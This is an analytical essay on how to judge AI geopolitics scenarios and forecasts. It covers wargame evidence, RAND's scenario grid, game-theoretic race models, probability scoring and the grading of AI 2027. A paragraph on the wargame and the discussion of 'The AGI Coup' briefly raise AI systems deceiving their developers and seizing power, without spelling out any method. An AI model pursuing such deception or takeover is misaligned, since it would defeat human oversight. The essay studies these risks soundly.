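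Taiwan mattered less in the game than in the written scenarios. Players often blockaded it or otherwise disrupted its chip exports, which slowed American research, but this rarely decided the game. RAND and CFG may have exaggerated Taiwan's importance, or the game may understate it. The answer depends on how much losing access to chips slows a team's research, which the game's designers and facilitators had to estimate.

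Players made few agreements to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly, and often broke the ones they made. Cheating also occurs in "The Corked Bottle", but the rules may encourage it. After an agreement, the facilitator can secretly ask each team whether it will comply or defect, and tell it how easy defecting would be, given the effort put into verification. Being asked reminds players that they can cheat. They also know that the game is nearly over, so they won't face the long-term consequences of ruining a treaty.

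Cyber theft often changed the race near the end. One side might lead in research while the other was better at hacking, so the leader could lose its secrets on the final turn. In CFG's "Arms Race", China falls behind again after stealing AI. A game that ends right after the theft leaves no time for that, so it can make stolen AI look more decisive than it would be.

Players on the government teams tended to react to problems that companies had already caused. The designers built part of this pattern into the game, in which companies race ahead and their products create new problems unless governments act early. Players could still have acted early but mostly did not. This is weaker evidence about actual governments than about the players, because actual governments can do more than two things at once.

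Some patterns in the games reflect beliefs about China. Players representing the Chinese government and a Chinese company usually cooperated closely, though nobody had told them to. American companies deceived their own government much more often. Facilitators also made it harder for the United States to nationalize a company, by requiring extra checks to represent opposition in Congress or the courts. These assumptions may be sensible, but they show how mostly Western groups expect Chinese officials to behave. Of the games, 21 took place in the United Kingdom, seven in the United States, eight entirely online and none in China.

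The players knew more about AI than the general public, and at least 39 of the 43 games included some who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. Many came from social circles already concerned about AI risk. All five conference games, for example, took place at events of the effective altruism movement, which has a strong interest in the subject. The game is also partly a teaching tool to raise awareness of catastrophic risks, so its organizers had less reason to recruit people who would play as if little were at stake.

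The evidence comes mainly from the memories of three facilitators, who helped design the game and co-wrote the paper. Each wrote down lessons separately, and then a co-author who had not run the games led a session to combine them. This reduced the chance that one facilitator's view would dominate, but the three had been exchanging lessons for years. They had filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems and generally describe patterns as "common" or "rare" instead of giving exact counts.

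The standard game also has no team playing an AI system. Dice and the facilitator's judgment determine whether the most advanced AI is safe, so nobody has to work out how an AI with its own aims would deceive its developers or gain allies. The game can show how competition might lead people to neglect safety, which is the first part of "The AGI Coup", but not how the coup itself would work. A player could take the part of the AI, but would have to guess at the plans of something far more capable.

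### Why repeated games do not give odds

Girven, of RAND, writes that the "Day After" games are meant to prepare people, not to predict what will happen. He also describes the runs as a growing empirical base for understanding how people deal with AGI policy. Both statements are reasonable, but the evidence is about the choices people make in crises that RAND selected. If every run of Two Moonshots includes a Chinese AGI program, more runs don't help estimate how likely such a program is.

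Intelligence Rising has more varied endings, but counting them can be misleading, as a simplified example with invented numbers shows. Suppose two teams build radically transformative AI on the final turn, each system is safe on a roll of three or higher on a six-sided die, and the game ends badly if either system is unsafe. Each system has a 2/3 chance of being safe, so the chance that both are safe is 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. Under these rules, about 56 percent of games will end badly.

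If the designers instead require a five or a six, the chance that both systems are safe falls to 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, and about 89 percent of games end badly. Playing thousands of games would give a very precise estimate of either figure, but the estimate would only reflect the threshold the designers chose, and nobody knows which threshold is right for real AI.

Players' decisions are harder to calculate in advance, but the frequencies of those decisions have a similar weakness. If the runner-up attacked in 30 of 43 games, a real government in the same position would not necessarily have a 70 percent chance of attacking. The players are not heads of government, they risk nothing by starting a war, and the same few people set the rules and judged the results. More games with the same design would repeat these biases, not average them out.

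Repeated play is more useful for comparisons. In the six published runs of Two Moonshots, participants chose their own assumptions. RAND could instead tell some groups that a follower could match AGI within six months and others that a follower could never catch up. If it assigned the groups at random and their advice differed consistently, that would be good evidence that the belief affected the advice. The effect might be larger or smaller in a real crisis, but scenario writers would know that this assumption deserves attention.

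Language models could make such comparisons much faster. Gruetzemacher and colleagues note that wargame designers have begun to use AI in their games, and a model could play the Chinese government a thousand times before a group of officials could meet for one game. But those runs would measure only how that model responds to a particular set of instructions. Its developer may have trained it to avoid violence or to agree with the user, and either tendency could affect whether it orders an attack. It may also have learned from published stories of an AI race, and so repeat the scenario that the game is supposed to test.

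Researchers would have to give models and people the same crisis, information and options to find out how they differ. They should compare the range of choices as well as the most common one, because copies of one model share the same training, while officials may disagree sharply, as in Two Moonshots. A close match would support using the model to try out rules or search for overlooked moves before inviting human players. It would not show whether either group behaves like the leaders who would decide in a real crisis.

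## Which conclusions follow from a scenario

A reader who has checked every causal link in "Mushroom Cloud Computing", filled in the missing step and found nothing wrong can conclude that a growing American lead in AI could push China into threatening Taiwan. People often draw stronger conclusions from scenarios, for example that a war is likely, that the set of scenarios covers everything worth worrying about, or that one factor decides the outcome.

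### What a scenario can support

A scenario can show that an outcome is possible, meaning consistent with what its writers know. The philosopher Gregor Betz (2016) defines possibility this way in *Fallacies in Scenario Reasoning*. Under this definition, new knowledge can make a possible future impossible. If Chinese leaders had already decided never to fight over chips, outside analysts who did not know this would still be right to call such a war possible.

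Showing that a scenario is consistent with existing knowledge takes some work. Betz (2010), in *What's the worst case?*, argued that one kind of possibility is not enough to describe what people know about the future. He calls a possibility "verified" once someone has shown that it fits with existing knowledge, and "falsified" once someone has shown that it is false given that knowledge. Many scenarios are neither. "Mushroom Cloud Computing" is closer to verified, because most of its steps resemble things governments have done before. Pavel and colleagues do not try to identify how AI systems would take power in "The AGI Coup". Nobody has shown that such a coup is impossible, but without the steps nobody can check whether it fits with what people know about computers and armies.

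A scenario can also show that an outcome depends on a stated assumption. China's threat makes sense only if controlling the key points in the chip supply chain would stop a rival's program. If it would not, Pavel and colleagues expect AGI to spread to many actors, which would probably prevent this crisis. But only this route to war depends on that assumption, since China might also invade Taiwan for reasons unrelated to AI.

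A scenario can supply a possible exception to a general claim. In "Mushroom Cloud Computing", a US lead in AGI does not make the United States safer. If that scenario is possible, it refutes the claim that a lead must always make the country safer, but not the claim that a lead usually does.

Even as an exception, the vignette has two gaps. The United States is ahead in AI, but nobody has built AGI yet, so the danger comes from pulling ahead rather than from having AGI. Judging whether the lead makes the United States safer also requires a comparison, and Pavel and colleagues tell no parallel story in which the lead is smaller. A critic could say that without the lead, Washington would have faced the same threat to Taiwan from a stronger China.

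Other analysts disagree about how a rival would respond. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), whose proposal the Canadian organizers cited, expect rivals to sabotage any bid for sole dominance in AI. A RAND newsletter, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, replies that the threat is not credible, because neither country could carry it out without using nuclear weapons. Analysts also disagree about racing. Its advocates often assume that ASI would bring a decisive military advantage, but Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the same assumption implies a race would make a great-power war more likely. Sarah Kreps argues nearly the opposite in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), saying that faster development could make relations between the powers more stable. The exception is possible on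 any of these views, but they differ on when it would hold, and another vignette would not settle that disagreement.

A possible exception is a good reason to look for policies that do not rely on the rule. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes one that aims to avoid strategic disaster whatever course AGI takes, rather than to win the race or slow it. But a possible exception is not enough reason to choose such a policy over the alternatives, since it may cost too much. Similarly, the possibility of many futures is not enough to support the finding in *AI National Security Scenarios* that governments "must prepare" for the full range of them. Far more futures are possible than any government can prepare for, so the "must" needs a further premise about the stakes, the costs or the odds. The organizers' emphasis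 on extreme harm supplies part of that premise.

### Likelihood, completeness and cause

RAND labels one of its eight scenarios "War" in the grid. This does not mean that war has a one-in-eight chance, since the analysts could have written three war scenarios or none. Betz finds this mistake in a review of 162 global energy scenarios, which concludes that some renewable sources are more likely than others to play an important role. Counting scenarios would tell us about likelihood only if they were a random sample of possible futures or covered the whole range, which is rarely the case.

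Pavel and colleagues state that their set is not comprehensive, but an official whose plan works in all eight scenarios may still feel safer than is justified. Betz describes a similar mistake by the UN's climate panel, which in 2001 based its range for future sea-level rise entirely on climate models. The models left out the melting of the polar ice sheets, so the panel understated the uncertainty. A policy that is safe in extreme scenarios may also be dangerous in the ones between them. For example, a chip policy might be harmless when the United States is far ahead or far behind, yet provoke a war when the two powers are close.

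It is also a mistake to treat whatever the good scenarios share as a requirement. Pavel and colleagues call investment in American AI leadership "a foundational strategy across multiple favorable scenarios". It appears in both scenarios in which the United States gains power, but only because they wrote it into both. Someone else could write a favorable scenario in which the United States follows closely behind another country and adopts AGI faster. Betz reports the same error in European energy studies, which concluded that an ambitious climate target required a sharp fall in energy demand because every scenario that met the target included one.

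A treaty in a scenario does not show that governments can obtain one. "The Corked Bottle" depends on a well-timed accident, which no diplomat can arrange.

### Possible, plausible and probable

CFG calls its scenarios "plausible trajectories", and Pavel and colleagues also describe their vignettes as plausible. *Plausibility indications in future scenarios* (2013) defines a plausible scenario as one with enough evidence behind it to be "occurrable". A future is possible if nothing known rules it out, and plausible if there is also positive evidence that each step could happen and lead to the next. Its probability measures how strongly to expect it, and the probabilities of a complete list of mutually exclusive futures must add up to 1.

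A long story can be plausible but improbable. Suppose each of the five links in "Cold War 2" has an 80 percent chance of holding, given the links before it. A reader would find every link plausible, but the chance that all five hold is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. Adding a well-supported sixth link might make the story more plausible by explaining how one event causes another, but it could not make the story more probable.

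Critics object that "plausible" is just an unstated probability judgement. The objection rests on probabilism, the view that probability is the right measure for every kind of uncertainty. In practice, a team that reduces hundreds of combinations to five has to reject some as far-fetched, and it is hard to see how "far-fetched" differs from "improbable". CFG, for example, removed one group of combinations because it found them unrealistic. Pavel and colleagues describe tail risks as having a low probability, which is a vague probability judgement.

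Defenders can reply that plausibility and probability follow different rules. The economist G. L. S. Shackle proposed measuring uncertainty by how surprised a person would be if something happened. War over Taiwan and continued peace might both be entirely unsurprising, even though raising the probability of one lowers that of the other. If someone thinks of a third outcome, the first two stay just as unsurprising, but an analyst who had divided all the probability between them has to reassign some of it. Derbyshire, in *Potential Surprise Theory as a theoretical foundation for scenario planning*, uses Shackle's theory to defend planners' preference for plausibility and their attention to extreme outcomes. The theory suits AGI fairly well, because nobody has a complete list of AGI's possible consequences.

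Plausibility can differ from probability, but a particular team may still confuse them. One check is whether the team would keep a scenario after learning that it had one chance in a thousand. RAND probably would, since it was looking for tail risks. If a team would drop the scenario, its judgement of plausibility is partly a judgement of probability, and readers need to know what threshold it used.

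A team can use both plausibility and probability to judge scenarios. Ramírez and Selin (2014), in *Plausibility and probability in scenario planning*, argue that planners have treated the two as rivals for too long, and that combining them opens up new ways to produce scenarios. For example, a team could select scenarios for plausibility and then say, in words or numbers, roughly how likely it thinks each one is.

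### Testing RAND's claim about centralization

According to their summary, Pavel and colleagues designed the scenarios to show that the degree of centralization is "a crucial determinant" of geopolitical outcomes. But every outcome appears in both rows of their grid, so a reader cannot tell who gains power from knowing only whether one actor leads or several race.

RAND's grid cannot show whether centralization affects the outcome, because its scenarios were chosen to include the same four outcomes with and without centralization. A doctor testing a drug would have the same problem if she picked four treated patients, one cured, one improved, one unchanged and one worse, and then picked four untreated patients in the same way. The two groups would match whether or not the drug worked. The matching outcomes in the grid are therefore not evidence that centralization makes no difference. If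 all eight scenarios are possible, however, the grid does support the conclusion that centralization alone does not determine the outcome.

Even the match between the rows depends on how RAND classifies its scenarios. "The AGI Coup" opens with a race between companies, and if RAND moved it to the upper row, no scenario with a single leader would weaken both sides.

Comparing the vignettes also does not isolate the effect of centralization, because other assumptions change along with it. "The New '90s" has fewer leading developers than "Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads", but its AGI also favors attack, rather than favoring neither attack nor defense, and the United States depends much less on its allies. Any of these differences could explain why the two worlds differ. Even if only centralization had changed, its effect might be different in a world with, say, friendlier relations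 between the United States and China.

The interviews give the claim better support. Experts regularly named centralization as important, and many argued that a few AGI systems would be easier to govern, while many systems would put the technology in untrustworthy hands. This reasoning is more useful than a count of the experts who agree with it, because critics can examine it. But the interviewers' list of futures had already prompted the experts to think about centralization. Pavel and colleagues also state the finding more strongly in their conclusion, where centralization is "perhaps the most crucial factor", than in their account of the interviews, where it is critical but not the only determinant.

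The stated assumptions also offer some support for the claim that centralization is crucial. If AGI is cheap and easy to copy, as in "The Wild Frontier", governments may have to deal with many threats at once, which is a good argument that centralization could matter. But "crucial" also implies a comparison with other factors, some of which might matter more. For example, if developers cannot make AGI pursue the goals they intend, people might lose control of it whether there is one system or a hundred.

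A fairer test would leave the endings open. A team could describe ten worlds that differ in how costly AGI is, how reliable it is and how hostile the powers are, then prepare two versions of each, one with a single developer and one with several. Writers who did not know the purpose of the test would continue the stories, and judges who did not know how the versions differed would decide who gained power. The team would then repeat the test, varying reliability instead of the number of developers. If the number of developers changed the outcome in eight worlds and reliability did so in three, centralization would look crucial, at least in the writers' judgement. To apply this result to actual states, the team would also need historical evidence, such as what happened as more countries acquired nuclear weapons.

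### What a formal model adds

A formal model derives its conclusions from its assumptions by calculation instead of relying on the writer's judgement. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race to AGI as a series of games between the United States and China. The simplest is a prisoner's dilemma. The economies grow fastest if both countries cooperate, but each country does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does, so both choose sabotage. Root then adds repeated rounds, preemptive strikes and destabilizing "wonder weapons" that come with AGI breakthroughs, and finds that each makes the competition more intense and less stable. Adding risks that accumulate over time, such as misuse or loss of control, could give both countries a reason to cooperate.

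An example with invented numbers shows how much the payoffs matter. Two countries each develop AGI either carefully or fast. The first to succeed gets 10 and the other gets 2. If they work at the same speed, they have equal chances, but a fast country has a three-in-four chance of beating a careful one. If the first AGI comes from a fast program, it harms both countries equally. The table gives each country's average result.

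| Choices | If the harm is 2 | If the harm is 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 6 each | 6 each |
| One fast, one careful | Fast 6.5, careful 2.5 | Fast 5, careful 1 |
| Both fast | 4 each | 2 each |

If the harm is 2, going fast is better against both a careful rival (6.5 instead of 6) and a fast one (4 instead of 2.5). Both countries therefore go fast and get 4 each, although each would have got 6 if both had stayed careful. If the harm is 4, going fast is better only against a fast rival, so two countries that trust each other can both stay careful. This is a trust dilemma, often called a stag hunt. It has two Nash equilibria, which are pairs of choices where neither country can gain by changing only its own choice. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* notes that the prisoner's dilemma has only one.

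Katzke and Futerman describe the race to ASI as a trust dilemma, while Root starts from a prisoner's dilemma. In the example, the two dilemmas differ only in how much harm a hasty program would do, including to the country that wins. Two written scenarios, one ending in sabotage and the other in a treaty, could easily differ in dozens of other ways, making the source of such a disagreement hard to see.

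Neither of RAND's game-theoretic papers tests the claim about centralization. Root models two main players throughout. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) also model two players in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, and assume that exactly one of them develops AGI. They find that countries are more likely to speed up when the benefits of being first exceed the perceived risks.

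A modeler would test the effect of centralization by changing only the number of developers. Suppose a third country joins the example, and a fast country is again three times as likely to win as each careful one. If all three are careful, each gets 4.67 on average. If the harm is 3, a country that speeds up alone gets 5, so it has a reason to speed up. With only two countries, it would get 5.75 by speeding up and 6 by staying careful. In this model, the third country changes whether a country gains by speeding up alone only when the harm is between about 2.7 and 3.6. Below that range, the country gains with either two or three countries, and above it, the country gains with neither.

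The example is about how carefully countries develop AGI, not who gains power, and its numbers aren't based on evidence. But it shows what a result about centralization could look like. It specifies when the number of developers matters, and anyone who disagrees with a payoff can change it and recalculate.

The calculation cannot show that the assumptions are true. Betz warns that a model's result does not even show that an outcome is possible if the model relies on assumptions known to be false, and simple games usually do. Abraham and colleagues, for example, give both countries the same information and the same view of the benefits and risks. Their model therefore excludes the possibility that China fears coming second more than the United States expects, which is one way the crisis in "Mushroom Cloud Computing" could begin.

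## Whether to attach probabilities

RAND's eight scenarios come without probabilities. An official who accepts all of them as possible still can't tell whether "Cold War 2" deserves ten times as much preparation as "The AGI Coup" or a tenth as much. Forecasters would try to estimate the odds, but many scenario planners think that nobody can do so honestly and that a made-up number is worse than none.

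### How forecasters keep score

A forecaster needs a question that events will clearly answer. *A Better Crystal Ball* (Scoblic and Tetlock, 2020) uses a "clairvoyance test", which a question passes if someone who could see the future could answer it without asking what it means. "Will AGI strengthen China?" fails because the clairvoyant would have to ask what counts as AGI and what kind of strength is meant. "On 31 December 2028, will a Chinese company's model be first on this public ranking?" passes if the question names the ranking and says what happens in a tie.

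The forecaster then gives a probability, and the answer produces a score. The usual one is the Brier score, which AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* explains as the average squared distance from the truth. An event counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. For a forecast of 70 percent:

- If the event happens, the score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09.
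- If it does not happen, the score is (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49.

Someone who always says 50 percent gets a Brier score of 0.25. Some forecasters add the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles every score. The Good Judgment Project, Tetlock's team in a US intelligence forecasting tournament, seems to have done this, since AI Impacts reports that giving every answer equal odds would have scored 0.53 in that tournament.

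Forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes that an event has a 70 percent chance can expect a score of 0.21 by saying so (0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49), and a worse score of 0.30 by claiming to be certain. But a single forecast is little evidence of skill, because events that a good forecaster gives a 70 percent chance should still fail to happen three times in ten. Only a long record can show whether the events someone gives a 70 percent chance happen about that often. In a study that Tetlock published in 2005, events that political experts called certain happened only 80 percent of the time.

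Tetlock's best forecasters in the later tournament scored 30 percent better than CIA analysts who could read classified information. Yet Scoblic and Tetlock concede that even the best do little better than chance on events three to five years away. This seriously limits the use of forecasts in planning for AGI, because a government may need to start work on a chip factory or a treaty at least that far ahead.

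Even a perfect forecast of the ranking would leave out most of what "Cold War 2" covers, such as what an equally strong China would mean for Taiwan and for safety talks. Scoblic and Tetlock similarly point out that estimating the chance that Vladimir Putin will leave office within two years doesn't show what his departure would mean for relations with Washington.

### Why planners want numbers

Planners can't prepare fully for every scenario. Scoblic and Tetlock cite an estimate that the United States spends $1.25 trillion a year on national security, yet it is still caught by surprise. They doubt that a set of scenarios in which China may rise, stagnate or collapse helps someone much in choosing a strategy. If two dangers would do equal harm and cost the same to prevent, but one is ten times as likely, a dollar spent on the more likely one prevents ten times as much expected harm. Even a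 rough ranking of dangers by likelihood would help officials spend money better.

A team that calls a war "low-probability, high-impact" has already made a claim about probability, but the phrase could mean one chance in ten or one in ten thousand. If the war would cost $1 trillion, the expected loss is $100 billion in the first case and $100 million in the second. A planner can calculate how likely a danger must be to justify the cost of a precaution, but must still judge whether the danger is that likely.

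### Why others refuse

The main objection to attaching probabilities is that there is no agreed model for calculating them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review of the field, describes models that estimate when AGI will arrive by comparing available computing power with that of the human brain. Estimates of the brain's computing power differ by orders of magnitude, and modest changes to them can shift the predicted date by decades. In a forecasting tournament on existential risk, superforecasters, who have excellent records on short-term questions, still disagreed substantially with subject experts about AI after months of structured discussion. These disputes concern only the technology. To estimate the probability of the "Mushroom Cloud Computing" scenario, an analyst would also need a model of how Beijing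 would react to losing.

A number can also suggest more knowledge than anyone has. *Limits of Prediction*, an article in the CIA journal *Studies in Intelligence*, reports that intelligence analysts do quite well when they extend present trends, but that even experienced ones are guessing when they forecast a break from the norm. AGI would be such a break. An analyst can give a range instead of a single number, but a range as wide as 1 to 40 percent is not much help in dividing a budget.

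A third objection is that RAND's eight scenarios overlap and leave some futures out, so their probabilities need not add up to 100 percent. A world could go through "Cold War 2" before "Mushroom Cloud Computing", as in CFG's "Arms Race". An official who split 100 percent among the eight would also assign no probability to a future in which AGI hardly changes which countries lead.

A team can assign probabilities to scenarios by turning each one into a broad category, such as "neither power is more than six months ahead", and adding a category for everything else. But each probability then applies to the category, not to the more detailed story.

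These objections don't justify doing nothing. Smith and Stern (2011), writing about climate policy, accept that analysts cannot calculate which policy has the best average result without usable probabilities, but argue that governments can still act rationally by treating policy as risk management.

### The climate dispute of 2001

Climate scientists had this argument a generation earlier. In 2000, the UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) published 40 scenarios of greenhouse gas emissions in the 21st century. Its report stated that none was the most likely and gave no probabilities.

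In 2001, the climate scientist Stephen Schneider objected to leaving out probabilities. According to the IPCC (2007), he and others argued that this would cause confusion, because users would pick scenarios arbitrarily or assume that all of them were equally likely. Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001) disagreed. Nakicenovic was the lead author of the emissions report. In *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate*, published in *Nature*, they wrote that researchers should study all the potential outcomes and "not try to guess which is likeliest to occur".

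Two weeks later, Wigley and Raper (2001) openly did what Schneider had warned about. To estimate the likely range of warming, they needed a probability for each emissions scenario. The IPCC had given none, so they treated all 35 scenarios in their study as equally likely. Their range for warming between 1990 and 2100 was 1.7 to 4.9°C. Another team, led by Reilly, used different methods and got 1.1 to 4.5°C.

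If the IPCC's writers had added ten more scenarios with heavy coal use, Wigley and Raper's method would have predicted more warming, even though nothing in the world had changed.

Opponents of attaching probabilities also had a good argument. According to the IPCC, the report's lead authors agreed unanimously that no method of assigning probabilities to a 100-year climate forecast was well enough accepted and documented to pass review. Social and economic trends late in the century were a particular problem. Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues (2004) discussed how experts should describe such uncertainties to decision-makers. The IPCC cites their essay for the view that climate change involves deep uncertainty, so probabilities elicited from experts may misrepresent what people do not know. It also presents a counterargument, a stronger form of Schneider's point, that decision-makers will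 assign probabilities anyway, without the techniques experts have for controlling well-known biases.

Schneider was right about how people use scenarios, but his opponents were also right that the numbers would have a weak basis. In 2007 the IPCC still described the weighting of different futures as a subject of "considerable debate".

Probabilities for AGI scenarios would have an even weaker basis than those for climate scenarios. Climate scientists could at least calculate roughly how much warming a given path of emissions would cause, but nobody can calculate how much power a given AI system would bring a country. Some of the uncertainty is also about what the scenarios' readers will choose to do. For example, the probability of "Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads" depends partly on decisions that American officials reading it may help make.

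But Schneider's warning also applies more strongly, because readers are apt to treat the cells of a neat grid as equally likely. A team that refuses to publish probabilities can at least state that its scenarios are not equally likely and name any it considers far less likely than the rest.

### *AI 2027* and its grading

*AI 2027*, by contrast, is a single detailed story by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that says its "goal is predictive accuracy". It covers many of the same topics as RAND's scenarios but gives figures. In mid-2026, for example, China has about 12 percent of the world's computing power for AI, its leading company is about six months behind the best American one, and Beijing starts to nationalize AI research.

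*AI 2027* is, in its writers' words, "one of many possible futures," and they don't expect all of it to happen. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, co-writer Lifland says that specific statements are less likely to be true than vague ones but give people something to examine. His team wanted the story to be as plausible as it could be at that level of detail.

Many readers read the title as a firm prediction. In November 2025, the team added a note explaining that it had considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, but that its median dates were somewhat later. Both can be true, because if 2027 has a 15 percent chance and every other year has less, 2027 is the most likely year even though there is an 85 percent chance that AGI arrives in another year or never.

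Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared the story's first months with what actually happened. They estimate that measurable progress ran at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. The table shows some of the results.

| Prediction | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, by mid-2025 | 85 percent | 74.5 percent |
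| Leading company's annualized revenue in late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over its American rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The 65 percent depends on how Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged. The mean of the individual predictions was 75 percent and the median was 84 percent. But seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, so they averaged across categories instead. This gave them a worse grade, which makes the result more credible. The grade for coding is harder to interpret. The length of coding tasks that AI can do grew at 66 percent of the pace shown on the team's original graph, but that graph contained an error, and progress slightly exceeded a central path from the team's model at the time. Whether the prediction missed depends on whether a reader judges it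 against the graph or the model.

The AI Futures Project also graded its estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research as behind schedule, mainly because it had since lowered its figure for early 2025. A trial by METR, an organization that tests AI systems, had found that programmers took longer with AI tools than without them. The project told a reader that it wished it had better estimates of the speedup, which largely determines how soon the story's later events could happen.

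The grading led to a new forecast. *AI 2027* depicts AI going from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027, starting 21 months after the scenario's publication. At 65 percent of the scenario's pace, reaching that starting point would take about 32 months, so the transition would run from the end of 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expect computing power and research staff to grow more slowly, so their adjusted forecast for the transition is mid-2028 to mid-2030.

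An exploratory scenario gives its writers no such opportunity to correct themselves. The team did grade its own work, but the grades cover technology and business in 2025, not the later parts about Chinese espionage or nationalization. The story also gives single figures without probabilities, so the grades can't be Brier scores. If a team predicts a figure of 85 percent and the result is 74.5, the prediction was wrong, but nobody can tell whether the team was overconfident without knowing how sure it was.

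### Does fast progress make politics predictable?

Some analysts think the geopolitics of fast AI progress should be easier to predict than most politics, because access to the best AI would outweigh every other factor. Once AI does most AI research, they argue, whoever has the best AI also improves it fastest, so their lead can only grow. Eventually they can overpower everyone else, unless a rival attacks first or people lose control of the AI. These analysts accept that prediction becomes harder if AI progress stalls before AI can automate research, because many factors would matter again.

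Even if leadership in AGI is the dominant factor, a forecaster still has to predict who will lead. If the United States has a 60 percent chance of leading and the leader has a 95 percent chance of dominating, the chance that the United States leads and dominates is 0.6 × 0.95 = 57 percent, not much better than a coin toss, because it is uncertain who will lead.

The argument also needs more than one factor to distinguish between dominance, a great-power war and the loss of human control, which are very different futures for policymakers. On this account, whether a rival attacks depends on how clearly it can see the leader's progress, and whether people lose control depends on how well they can direct the AI.

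*AI 2027* relies on much the same feedback between AI and research but reaches the opposite conclusion about predictability. Its writers extrapolated trends to the end of 2026 and considered everything after that much less certain, because AI would by then be speeding up its own development. They thought the progress depicted in 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from about ten weeks to five years. Feedback also magnifies small errors. If a lead of a few weeks can become decisive, forecasters have to estimate it accurately, and Lifland and Kokotajlo found that the top American companies were no more than about two months apart.

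Historical evidence also gives little support to the idea that an early lead in AI would keep growing. Sarma and colleagues cite Jeffrey Ding's argument that in past technological revolutions, the balance of power shifted toward countries that spread a technology widely through their economies, and not necessarily toward its pioneers. AI that automates research might be an exception, but nobody has observed one yet. The idea that leads grow doesn't justify confident odds today. It is most useful as a conditional claim that if automating research does make leads grow, long periods of parity like "Cold War 2" become less likely.

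### How far the forecasts diverge

By early 2026, published forecast dates for AGI and related events ranged over most of a century. Much of the spread arose because people were forecasting different things. The table combines Lifland and Kokotajlo's dates with others that Sarma and colleagues report. Metaculus is a public forecasting site, and the Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular panel of AI experts.

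| Who | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, February 2026 | AI fully automates coding | Median 2029 |
| Lifland, February 2026 | AI fully automates coding | Median in the early 2030s |
| Metaculus users, early 2026 | AGI by the site's own test, which is easier than many definitions | Median about 2033 |
| AI researchers, surveyed in 2023 | Machines outperform people at every task | Even chance by 2047 |
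| The same survey | Full automation of labor | Even chance by 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel, 2025 | AI solves a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040 | One quarter of experts gave it 81 percent, another quarter only 30 percent |

These dates belong to different events, so it makes no sense to average them. Sarma and colleagues explain the 69-year gap between the two survey answers partly by the time it takes to put machines to work, but they also list it as an effect of the survey's wording. If wording accounts for much of the gap, the respondents did not have very firm views.

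Differences in definition don't explain all of the disagreement between forecasts. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence about a year after AI automates coding, and Lifland about two years after, so both expect machines that outperform people at everything well before 2047. Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel all answered the same question, yet some thought the event almost three times as likely as others did.

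Most of the forecasts have moved closer to the present. The Metaculus median was about 2070 in 2020, and the survey date moved from 2060 to 2047 in a year. During 2025, however, the AI Futures Project's writers moved their dates later. Sarma and colleagues think the difference between 2027 and 2030 matters little in practice, but it could determine whether a three-year project finishes in time.

Forecasters' records on short-term questions can help a little in judging their AGI forecasts. In a survey of forecasts for 2025, participants expected the best model to score 88 percent on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, and it reached 81. They also underestimated the combined revenue of the companies trying to build AGI by about half. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that people can expect AGI to arrive late for different reasons. Some expect test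 scores to rise slowly, while others expect them to rise quickly but don't think they mean much. A good record of predicting test scores doesn't show whether a forecaster is right about what the scores mean.

### Tying forecast questions to scenarios

Scoblic and Tetlock propose combining scenarios with probability forecasts. Analysts first write scenarios for the distant future, then find a cluster of questions about the near future whose answers would show which scenario is emerging. Forecasters assign probabilities to the possible answers, not to the scenarios, and revise their forecasts as news comes in.

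Their example uses four futures for China in 2050 from a RAND report on Chinese strategy. Questions for one of them, "Triumphant China", include whether China would control Itu Aba, an island held by Taiwan, at the end of 2020, and whether its economy would grow by more than 10 percent in 2023. If forecasters raised the chance of a takeover of the island from 10 to 20 percent, the US Navy would learn something useful before anything happened. If the forecasts on all the questions moved in the same direction, Washington might reconsider its strategy.

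This improves on ordinary signposts in two ways. The clairvoyance test requires analysts to say exactly what they are looking for, which makes it harder to treat whatever happens as confirmation. A rising probability also gives an earlier warning than an event does.

How much an answer reveals depends on how much more likely it is in one scenario than in another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is an 80 percent chance of a Chinese model being within six months of the best American one at the end of 2028 if the world is heading for "Cold War 2", and a 20 percent chance if it is heading for "The New '90s". A "yes" then multiplies the odds of "Cold War 2" against "The New '90s" by four, and a "no" divides them by four. An official who began with even odds would be at four to one after a "yes".

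This calculation compares only two scenarios, so it doesn't require a complete list of futures. Analysts can also use it to find weak questions. If growth above ten percent had a three percent chance in "Triumphant China" and one percent in the other futures, a "no" would barely change the odds, multiplying them by 0.97/0.99, or about 0.98. But analysts can't multiply the effects of two questions about the same thing, such as two similar rankings of AI models, which is one reason Scoblic and Tetlock want clusters to be diverse.

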